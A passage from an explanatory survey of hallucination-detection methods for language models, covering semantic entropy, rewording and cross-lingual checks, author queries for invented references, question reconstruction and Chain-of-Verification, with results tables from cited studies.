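In this example, temperatures of 0.5 and 1 separate the two cases about equally well. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

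Limits on which tokens the software can draw also affect agreement. At each step, Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of most probable tokens that covered 90% of the probability, with a maximum of 50 tokens. A name with a probability of 0.95 appears in every sample because it covers the 90% alone. This removes noise from well-learned facts, but it makes a wrong name with the same probability look certain. Google's example settings use a top-K limit of 3, which allows at most three different first tokens and so could make guesses about an obscure person look more consistent than they are.

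More samples give a more precise estimate of how concentrated the answers are. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time, five samples all repeat it in about 33% of cases and ten samples in about 11%. Five samples can split into groups in only seven ways (all five alike, four and one, and so on), while ten can split in 42. With five samples, discrete entropy therefore has seven possible values, and many right and wrong answers will get the same score.

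Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, estimate that such checks take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. Some of this computation is redundant. Among samples from Llama2-7B-Chat, more than 70% of pairs began with the same words, and these shared openings made up more than a quarter of all words. The researchers' software saves the calculations for each finished answer and reuses them while a new answer matches it. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that probably repeat the question, so that more openings match. This made generation up to three times faster, with no loss in AUROC. At that speed, ten samples would take about as long as three or four normally do.

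### Recent tests on small models

Newer studies reach different conclusions about whether the extra samples are worthwhile. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared semantic entropy with probes that use the model's hidden states. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on small on-device models, including one that uses the token margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. Probes and token margins both need only one answer. The AUROC values below are for TriviaQA, the set of quiz questions.

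| Model | Semantic entropy | Best single-answer method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.770 (probe) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.816 | 0.769 (probe) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.786 | 0.802 (probe) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.691 | 0.718 (token margin) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.892 | 0.887 (token margin) |

Semantic entropy has a clear advantage for the two 8-billion-parameter models, but the differences for the smaller ones are within the margin of error. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the best probe beat semantic entropy for all three models in the first study, although only narrowly for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU questions normally offer four options, so even random guesses often match, which would help explain why semantic entropy did worse there.

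The results for the two 3-billion-parameter models are especially uncertain. Out of 200 questions, Llama 3.2 3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5 3B only 5. Moving one of Qwen's 5 right answers from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change its AUROC by 0.2. The best detector for Llama was a simple measure of word overlap between samples, with an AUROC of 0.836. *Does the Ranking Hold?* treats this measure as statistically tied with the more elaborate sampling methods on both models. For short answers, there is little evidence that a second model for comparing meanings is worth running.

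Even a good AUROC can't make up for so few correct answers. If the suspicion scores of Qwen's right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a limit that let through half the right answers would pass two or three of them and about eight wrong ones.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports a much worse result for semantic entropy. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 150 questions, and the sampling methods used five samples at temperature 0.7. Right answers had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.47. Cherif then reversed the score, which raised the AUROC to 0.527. A simpler measure of overlap between the samples reached 0.638. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in its own claims, had the highest AUROC, at 0.688.

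Cherif suggests that small models repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in more varied ways. This is plausible for TruthfulQA, which targets misconceptions and supplied a third of the questions. The models got 93% of those questions wrong but only 2.5% of a set of school science questions, so a detector could raise its overall score just by telling the two sets apart. The ranking is also uncertain, because sample overlap leads self-evaluation by 0.686 to 0.627 if each combination of model and question set counts equally. The paper also describes self-evaluation inconsistently, first as the model's own ratings and elsewhere as a similarity measure, and its results come from a single run.

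*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared methods that sample several answers with methods that use only one, on the larger model GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, semantic entropy, which uses several answers, scored 0.84, the same as the average token entropy of a single answer. Sampling helped with programming tasks, where semantic entropy scored 0.85 and the best single-answer method scored 0.76.

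A developer who runs a small model locally can read its token probabilities with almost no extra computation, so it makes sense to try the token margin before generating ten samples. Sampling is more useful when an app shows only the finished text, and unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled questions for training.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are true. Qwen3-1.7B confidently but wrongly named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president. If each sample had a 95% chance of naming him, ten samples would all agree about 60% of the time. A correct answer with the same probability would produce ten matching samples just as often, so neither agreement nor entropy could distinguish the two. Drawing a hundred samples would not help, because it would only measure the same distribution more precisely.

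Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors by defining a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gives the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and at other times a similar but wrong one. They explicitly leave out misconceptions learned from false training text, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

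Their AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless counts every wrong answer as an error, including kinds they don't class as confabulations. They therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, and infer from it that arbitrary errors were a major share of these models' mistakes. That inference is reasonable for the models and questions they tested, but their definition of confabulation doesn't cover every fabricated answer. A model that gives 1 January for every birthday it hasn't learned is fabricating dates, but semantic entropy would rate them as certain because they don't vary. Models that write code can similarly invent the same software package in every run.

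Alansari and Luqman describe the same weakness in uncertainty-based detection generally, and add that self-consistency checks depend heavily on how varied the prompts are.

### Confident errors about facts the model has learned

A model can also be consistently wrong about a fact that it gives correctly in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) searched for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions within two longer prompts. One was a child's request for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a difficult test that one of them only needed to pass. If greedy decoding now produced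 a wrong answer, the model had made an error despite having learned the fact.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's margin over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

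Chat training made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral 7B's wrong answers to the child's request had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Size didn't help, since Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its wrong answers as Gemma 2 9B.

These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to collect the high-certainty errors under each of two prompts. Of the questions in either collection, 16.7% appeared in both, compared with 2.7% for randomly chosen errors. They also tried to filter out wrong answers by withholding those with low certainty. Measuring certainty by the diversity of repeated samples let through more wrong answers than using token probability or predictive entropy, which averages the unpredictability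 of the outputs.

The 10% to 40% range is a share of wrong answers only, and it comes from prompts the researchers chose for causing errors. Any cutoff that accepts most right answers will also accept some wrong ones. The study also left out facts the models had never learned, such as most obscure birthdays. It therefore doesn't show how many fabricated answers would pass a sampling check in ordinary use.

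Ten matching samples can reflect the prompt as much as the model's stored knowledge. Repeating the question inside the Alice and Bob story would often produce the same wrong answer. Also asking it without the story would expose a disagreement, because the model answered that version correctly all six times.

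## Rewording and translating the question

Rewording or translating a question can expose errors that one particular wording causes, but not errors that the model makes however the question is worded.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often models change their answers when a question's form changes but its meaning stays the same. They tested 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, 14 of them small, on eight factual benchmarks, using 10 to 50 equivalent forms of each question. In TruthfulQA, six sample questions with answers precede the real one, and they shuffled these into 50 orders. In Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options into 20 orders. Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, has nothing to shuffle, so a separate program paraphrased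 each passage ten times.

Let $G(p^i(x_k))$ be the option that model $G$ picks for question $x_k$ in form $p^i$. Ambiguity is the share of the $n$ questions for which at least two forms lead to different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so a single deviating form is enough to make a question ambiguous. Self-consistency describes one question and is the probability that two randomly chosen forms lead to the same answer:

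$$SC_{x_k} = 1 - \Pr_{i,j}\!\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right].$$

Ganesh and colleagues call an answer stable ("prompt-agnostic") if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 forms of the question, the model must pick the same option in at least 18.

Llama 2 13B Chat got 34.8% of Med-HALT right, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across the 20 orders. Yet its ambiguity was 60.5%, so it changed its answer to most of the questions at least once. Its accuracy stayed stable because each new order turned some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, while switches between two wrong options didn't affect accuracy. Similarly, a model that always picked the first of five options would be right about 20% of the time in every order, although nearly all its answers would change.

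That example also shows a weakness of shuffling options. A model may change its answer because it favors a position in the list rather than because it hasn't learned the fact.

### Errors that survive every form

Llama 3 8B and its chat version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, both gave a wrong answer to a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base model picked different drugs when the order of the options changed. The chat version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. A user who reordered the options would therefore see a reason to doubt the base model's answer but not the chat version's.

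Most errors on Med-HALT were unstable, and many of the published examples involve numbers. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, picked 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, depending on the order. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent. The same model always named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

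| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Wrong, among answers that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 18.5% | at least 64% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 52% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | Med-HALT | 40.1% | 48.3% | at least 22% |
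| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 49% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Llama 3 8B Instruct never changed its answer to 69% of the Med-HALT questions. Its accuracy was 34.6%, so it can have answered at most 34.6% of the questions correctly in every order. It therefore gave the same wrong answer all 20 times to at least 34.4% of the questions, about half of the 69%.

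On Med-HALT, the chat version of Llama 3 8B is more consistent than the base model, but the base model is more accurate, so a user who judged the two by consistency would trust the less accurate model.

The benchmarks contrast partly because TruthfulQA was designed to target misconceptions. The tests also differed in method, since one varied the sample questions and the other varied the answer options. Results for invented birthdays would probably be closer to the Med-HALT results than to the Rosa Parks example, because no popular belief supports any particular date.

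### What detection scores follow

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common detection scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or only stable answers from unstable ones. The scores were perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own answer a low probability; entropy over the answer options; the similarity between the model's hidden states with and without the answer; and the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. The last score is based on an idea from SelfCheckGPT but uses no resampling.

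For every model, the researchers averaged each score over the right answers and over the wrong ones. They applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the 16 differences lean in one direction more than chance would explain. They repeated this with stable and unstable answers. The table shows how many scores had a significant difference (p below 0.05).

| Benchmark | Right against wrong | Stable against unstable |
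|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The paper concludes that detectors find consistency rather than correctness. That is clearly true of TruthfulQA, but on the other two benchmarks most of the scores also differed between right and wrong answers, probably because unstable answers are often wrong. A score that tracks stability therefore picks out many errors, but it fails when the errors are stable. The test compares only averages, so it doesn't show how well any score would rank individual answers. It also leaves out semantic entropy and other scores based on repeated samples.

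All the answers were multiple choice. Ganesh and colleagues avoided free text because comparing free answers would need another model as a judge, which could make its own mistakes. Random wrong guesses match much more often among a few options than among 364 wrong dates, so rewording may catch invented dates more easily than these results suggest, though the study can't confirm this.

### Rewording as a check

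*SAC3* (2023) detects fabricated answers by asking the model semantically equivalent questions and comparing the answers, in addition to sampling the original question. The equivalent questions reduced errors that sampling alone missed, possibly because they removed an ambiguity in the original. For example, the answer to "Who won Best Actor in 1968?" could be Rod Steiger, who won at the ceremony held in 1968, or Cliff Robertson, who won for a film released that year. Asking about "the ceremony held in April 1968" makes clear which is meant. *SAC3* also uses a second model for errors that persist after rewording.

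A paraphrase that changes the meaning can also make answers disagree when the model has made no mistake. Ganesh and colleagues did not check their automatic paraphrases for this, so some of the 37–48% ambiguity on Wiki-FACTOR may come from passages whose meaning had changed.

Small differences in phrasing can have large effects when the prompt already contains a false answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that first stated a wrong capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital in one of five ways. They compared the probabilities of the real capital and the planted one. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital the higher probability after a plain question, but did so for 95% of the prompts when the last line was "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The gap between the best and worst phrasing was 83 points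 for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, but only 7 to 16 points for the older GPT-2 models.

Without the false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals. The phrasing therefore affected whether the model used its memory or the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested ordinary recall with only one phrasing, so the 95-point swing is not an estimate of how much rewording changes an ordinary answer. The swing is, however, another reason to ask each question in a new conversation. Stating the false capital twice before the plain question made all the Pythia models, another open family, prefer it in 85–97% of cases.

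Rewording can help even when the model has access to a search tool. In one of Ganesh and colleagues' examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose 1992 as the year a bar owner called Tarracino retired, with a self-consistency of 0.82, but the correct year was 1989. After the researchers added a Wikipedia search, only some paraphrases retrieved the document with the correct year. The model chose the correct year only when it had that document, so its self-consistency fell to 0.45. This drop was useful because it exposed an error that the earlier high agreement had hidden.

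### Questions about related facts

A model that has learned a fact well should also know related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use this idea in a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief. For a question $q^*$ with the correct answer $a^*$, and $m$ related questions $q_i$ with correct answers $a_i$, it is

$$S = \hat p(a^*\mid q^*)\,\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(a_i\mid q_i)^{1/m},$$

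where each $\hat p$ is the share of samples that are correct. Suppose a model gets the main question right every time and four related questions right in 10, 8, 5 and 2 of ten samples. The score is $(1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2)^{1/4}$, or about 0.53. By this formula, a single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

Xu and colleagues assembled 2,000 facts from science, culture, social science and sport. A language model proposed related questions, and people checked them, leaving about eight per fact. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each related one, at temperature 0.7. They kept only facts that a model got right in all 30 samples, then tried to change the model's answers by adding false or misleading statements from other agents or from sources such as blogs and academic papers.

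In a pilot with 995 such facts, this pressure cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on him. In the main experiment, accuracy fell less for facts with high scores. The table gives the fall in percentage points when other agents supplied the misleading statements.

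| Model | Highest-scoring 35% of facts | Lowest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

These models are about twice the size of the largest small ones. More importantly, calculating the score requires already having the right answers. The score shows how stable a model's correct answers are, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether it detects false ones.

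A user without an answer key could still look for contradictions. Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955 at the age of 76. If a model said that he was born in 1889 and died in 1955 at the age of 76, at least one of the three answers would be wrong. The user would need to ask these questions in separate conversations too.

### Pooling answers across languages

Translation changes nearly every token in a question. The facts a model can recall also differ between languages, because people write more about a local subject in the local language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether using several languages improves recall. Their two benchmarks cover 17 languages. CLIKE contains questions about facts that appear in Wikipedia in all the languages tested, while ECLeKTic contains questions about subjects that have an article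 in only one of them. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, so the results are only a rough guide to small models.

| Method on CLIKE | Right |
|---|---|
| One direct answer in the question's language | 54.6% |
| One answer in that language, after reasoning | 62.1% |
| 13 such answers, majority vote | 61.2% |
| One answer through English | 66.2% |
| One answer through a language the model chooses | 70.6% |
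| One answer through each of 13 languages, majority vote | 72.3% |
| 13 answers, each through a language the model chooses after considering the fact's origin, majority vote | 75.0% |

Pooling answers across thirteen languages improved recall by about 10 points, while thirteen repeats in the same language were no better than one. Most of that gain is possible without a vote, because a single answer through a language the model chooses gets within 2 points of the 13-language majority.

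For 86.3% of the questions, the answer was right in at least one of the 13 languages, though some of these right answers will be lucky guesses. For about one question in seven, the right answer appeared but lost the vote. Majority voting is especially doubtful for local facts, which a model may recall in only a few languages. On ECLeKTic, a method that also considers minority answers gained 16.0 points over a direct answer, compared with 15.3 for a majority vote, but that difference is too small to show which method is better.

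### Agreement without accuracy

Answers in two languages agree more often when the model is right more often, so Diskind and colleagues separated this effect from other changes in agreement. They grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They then calculated how much overall agreement the new method would produce if it changed only the sizes of these groups, with the match rate within each group staying the same as under the ordinary method. Using all the languages produced 6 points more agreement than this calculation predicts.

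Suppose that under the ordinary method, answers match in 95% of the pairs where both are right, 5% where one is right and 30% where both are wrong. If the new method divides the pairs into 65%, 15% and 20%, the predicted agreement is

$$0.65\times0.95 + 0.15\times0.05 + 0.20\times0.30 \approx 68.5\%.$$

(All these numbers are invented.) An observed 74.5% would be 6 points higher.

Diskind and colleagues regard the extra agreement as a benefit because it makes applications more predictable, but it may be a drawback for fact-checking. Right answers nearly always match already, and a right answer can hardly match a wrong one, so much of the increase probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. In the example, the match rate among those pairs, which is the error agreement rate, would have to rise from 30% to 60%. A higher error agreement rate makes agreement weaker evidence of truth.

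Disagreement is also ambiguous, because some questions have several correct answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models the same questions in six languages, with ten samples at each of two temperatures. Manev converted the answers to English and compared their frequencies across languages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the same answers appear equally often in two languages. The average distance was 0.13 for capitals but about 0.40 for occupations and cities of origin. A model can call a person with two nationalities German in one language and American in another without either answer being false.

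Dates can cause the same problem. Alexander Pushkin was born on 26 May 1799 in the calendar Russia used at the time and on 6 June in the modern one.

Translating the question is also a poor check when the model is unreliable in the second language. In *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic. The Arabic score is close to chance, so the Arabic verdict will match the English one about half the time whether or not the English one is right, and a match is almost no evidence that it is. Across the eight models, a claim that a model judged correctly in English had a 15.7% chance of a wrong verdict in another language.

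### Names across scripts

A model can also give different answers in two languages because it fails to connect two spellings of a name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes recall in another language as three steps. The model converts the question into an internal representation that languages share, finds the answer there, and writes it in the language of the question. If the first step fails for an unfamiliar spelling, the model can't find a fact it has stored. If the last step fails, it finds the right person but writes the wrong name.

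Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked each model for the facts and, separately, for translations of the names involved. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. Adding the subject's English name in brackets after the original raised recall from 48% to 54% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English text.

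Names can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-1.7B got at least one of the four possible translations right for 91% of the facts it was tested on across pairs of languages, but recalled only 32% correctly in both languages.

The program that compares the answers can make similar mistakes. "Род Стайгер" is "Rod Steiger" in Russian, but a letter-by-letter comparison would count the two as a disagreement. A small model converting the name back might write "Staiger", which would still fail a strict comparison. Numbers are easier to compare, so translation is more practical for checking years than names.

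The same account explains why a model can give the same wrong answer in several languages. If the model finds the answer in a shared representation, a false association there will produce the same mistake in every language that uses it. Ahmad and colleagues found further evidence of such sharing. A simple classifier could separate true claims from false ones in the Llama model's hidden states for Arabic, with an AUROC of 0.871. Shifting and rotating those states to line up with the English ones raised the model's own score from 0.523 to 0.841. Neither study measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer to an open question in different languages. Liu and colleagues count only facts that a model gets right in both languages.

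### One founding year, two answers

Diskind and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that a model gets wrong when it reasons in English and right when it reasons in Japanese. A checker who doesn't know the correct answer can tell only that the two answers differ.

Suppose a small model gives 1958 as the founding year of Hunan Normal University when asked in English, and 1938, the correct year, when asked in Chinese. Assume that for facts like this the model is right 20% of the time in English and, independently, 50% of the time in Chinese, and that two wrong answers match 5% of the time. The possible outcomes are as follows.

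| Outcome | Probability | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Chinese answer is right | $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ | 45% |
| Only the English answer is right | $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ | 11% |
| Both are wrong and differ | $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.38$ | 43% |
| Both are right | $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ | – |
| Both are wrong and match | $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ | – |

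The checker should reject 1958, which now has only an 11% chance of being right. 1938 is four times as likely but still more likely to be wrong than right, so the checker should withhold it too or look it up. Two matching years would have been right 83% of the time. Asking in eleven more languages and taking the majority could make the result worse if most of those languages led the model to 1958.

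## Checking invented references by asking who wrote them

Besides rewording or translating a question, which asks for the same fact again, a checker can ask for a second fact that exists only if the first answer is true. For example, if a model invents a book title, it can't have learned who wrote the book. If a user asks for the author in several separate conversations, the model has to guess each time, and its guesses will probably differ.

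Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this idea on books and articles about computer science. Invented references had already caused trouble in court, where a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

### A thousand titles from each model

The researchers picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked six models for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title, in quotation marks, and labelled it invented if there were no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing label on at least 99.

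The search can wrongly count an invented title as real when it forms part of a longer real title. This happened in Bing with ChatGPT's "Linear logic and its applications". The closest real title was *Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications*.

For each title, the researchers asked the model that had produced it two kinds of question. One kind, the direct query, asked whether the reference existed. It had three versions: a plain question, one that mentioned that a language model had written the title, and one that also listed other titles for comparison. The score was the share of ten sampled answers that contained "yes".

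For the indirect query, the researchers asked a model who wrote the reference. They did this in three separate sessions, then had the same model rate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and used the average as the score. In one example, a model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. But it attributed the paper to Mark Braverman and three others in one session and to Ran Gelles and two others in another, so the overlap was zero.

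### Why the author is a better question

A direct query is a yes/no question, so wrong answers to it always match. If a title sounds plausible, a model may answer "yes" every time, as Agrawal and colleagues saw with invented surveys and book chapters. A question about authors has thousands of possible wrong answers. Unless the title suggests a particular person, two sessions will rarely invent the same author, so the error agreement rate is low.

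Asking for the list of references again would be a weaker check, because the question would still contain the topic that prompted the invented title and could prompt it again.

Asking who wrote a reference fails when its invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many of the invented titles combined pieces of existing ones, so such errors are hard to avoid. Asking for the year or publisher might expose some of them, but a real paper can have several correct years if it appeared at a workshop before a journal.

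### How well the queries worked

| Model | Titles invented | Best single type of query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct and indirect about equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, but ineffective |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect, but ineffective |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, but ineffective |

For GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUROC of 0.878 and the plain direct query 0.887. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates of invention are weak evidence of how often current models invent references.

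The published examples give a rough idea of what a user would gain. Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores of 30 invented and 30 real titles from each of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The last two columns combine these scores with each model's rate of invention, assuming the user keeps only titles with an overlap above 0.5.

| Model | Real titles kept | Invented titles kept | Coverage | Invented, among titles kept |
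|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 40% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24% | 8% |

The check would cut the share of invented titles from about half to less than a tenth, but it would also discard many real ones. Eight of ChatGPT's 30 real titles scored zero, as most of the invented ones did. The 8% figures depend on only three invented titles, so the true values could be quite different.

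None of the queries worked well for the two small models, and the results for Llama 2 7B were the worst. A likely reason is that small models can't recall who wrote many real books. Suppose Llama 2 7B gives consistent authors for 20% of its real titles and 5% of its invented ones. Of its 1,000 titles, about 317 are real and 683 invented, so about 63 real and 34 invented titles would pass. About a third of the titles that passed would be invented, and the user would have lost 80% of the real ones.

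The design may also have put small models at a disadvantage, because each model had to compare its own author lists. Ordinary code could do this instead, but the researchers found simple text matching inaccurate for names. They describe their queries as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and acknowledge that looking references up in a publication index would detect invented ones more accurately.

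### Rebuilding the question from the answer

Another way to ask a related question is to work backwards from the answer, which *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) does in four steps.

1. Give the model a few example questions with answers, followed by the real question, such as which actors played in the 1995 film *Jumanji*. Record its answer.
2. Reverse the examples so that each answer comes before its question. Add the model's answer at the end and have it write the missing question. Do this five times, raising the temperature from 0.6 towards 1.
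3. Use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to convert the original question and the five rebuilt ones into vectors.
4. Average the similarity between the original vector $u$ and each rebuilt vector $v_k$:

$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{u\cdot v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

An answer counts as fabricated if the average is below 0.91, since a false cast list should lead the model to a different film.

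The researchers tested 3,000 questions about film casts and 3,000 about the author and year of a book. Llama 2 7B got 87% of the film questions and 66% of the book questions wrong, although a cast list had to match the record closely to count as correct. The table shows AUROC values for both small models and includes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 sampling method, for comparison.

| Check | 7B, films | 7B, books | 13B, films | 13B, books |
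|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.751 |
| Rebuilt by the same model | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Rebuilt by GPT-3 and both Llama models | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.842 | 0.807 |

When a small model rebuilt its own questions, it detected fabricated answers about as well as ordinary sampling did. Adding other models clearly improved detection. Neither method ran entirely on the small model, since SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to compare samples and the rebuilding method used an OpenAI embedding model. On films, rebuilding the question once gave Llama 2 7B an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.830 for rebuilding it five times at a constant temperature, so a phone app could avoid most of the extra computation by rebuilding it only once.

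For Llama 2 7B's film answers, the three-model version reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, which is the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. But Llama 2 7B was wrong so often that many errors would still get through. Of 1,000 answers, 130 would be right and 870 wrong. If the check were 81% accurate on both groups, it would pass 105 of the right answers and 165 of the wrong ones, so about 61% of the answers a user saw would be wrong.

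Working backwards is also unsuitable for some facts. Thousands of people share any given birthday, so a model can't get from a date back to Adam Kalai even if the date is right. Partly false answers can also go undetected, because a cast list with one invented actor among the real stars of *Jumanji* still points to *Jumanji*. Alansari and Luqman likewise report that consistency checks are weak at catching subtle factual errors. Sometimes a model linked a question and a false answer so strongly that it rebuilt the exact question from that answer. Yehuda and colleagues call this "hallucinating back and forth", and found that it happened less when several models did the rebuilding.

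### Answering without sight of the draft

Longer answers contain many claims, each of which could have its own checking question. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model do all the work in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims.
3. It answers these questions.
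4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York City included Hillary Clinton. When given the checking question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model correctly answered Chicago, so the final list did not include her.

The researchers varied the text available to the model during the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one text that included the draft. In the two-step version, it answered them in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gave each question its own prompt, so the answers could not influence one another either. In "factor and revise", the model also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step before rewriting the draft.

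All these results are from Llama 65B, which is much too large to count as a small model. The first column shows the share of listed items that were correct for 56 questions about people's professions and birthplaces, and the second shows the same for 55 questions about Wikipedia categories. The last column shows an automatic score for the share of facts in biographies that were supported.

| Version | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Biographies |
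|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft gave better results than the joint version in every available comparison. If the model can see a draft that says Clinton was born in New York, its most likely answer is New York again. Because the model is copying the draft, the error agreement rate approaches 1. The prompts that called London the capital of Poland had a similar effect.

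A checking question can also reveal the draft's claim. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. In the factored version, 22% of items on the category lists were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions. A good checking question therefore names the person but leaves out the date or place that needs checking.

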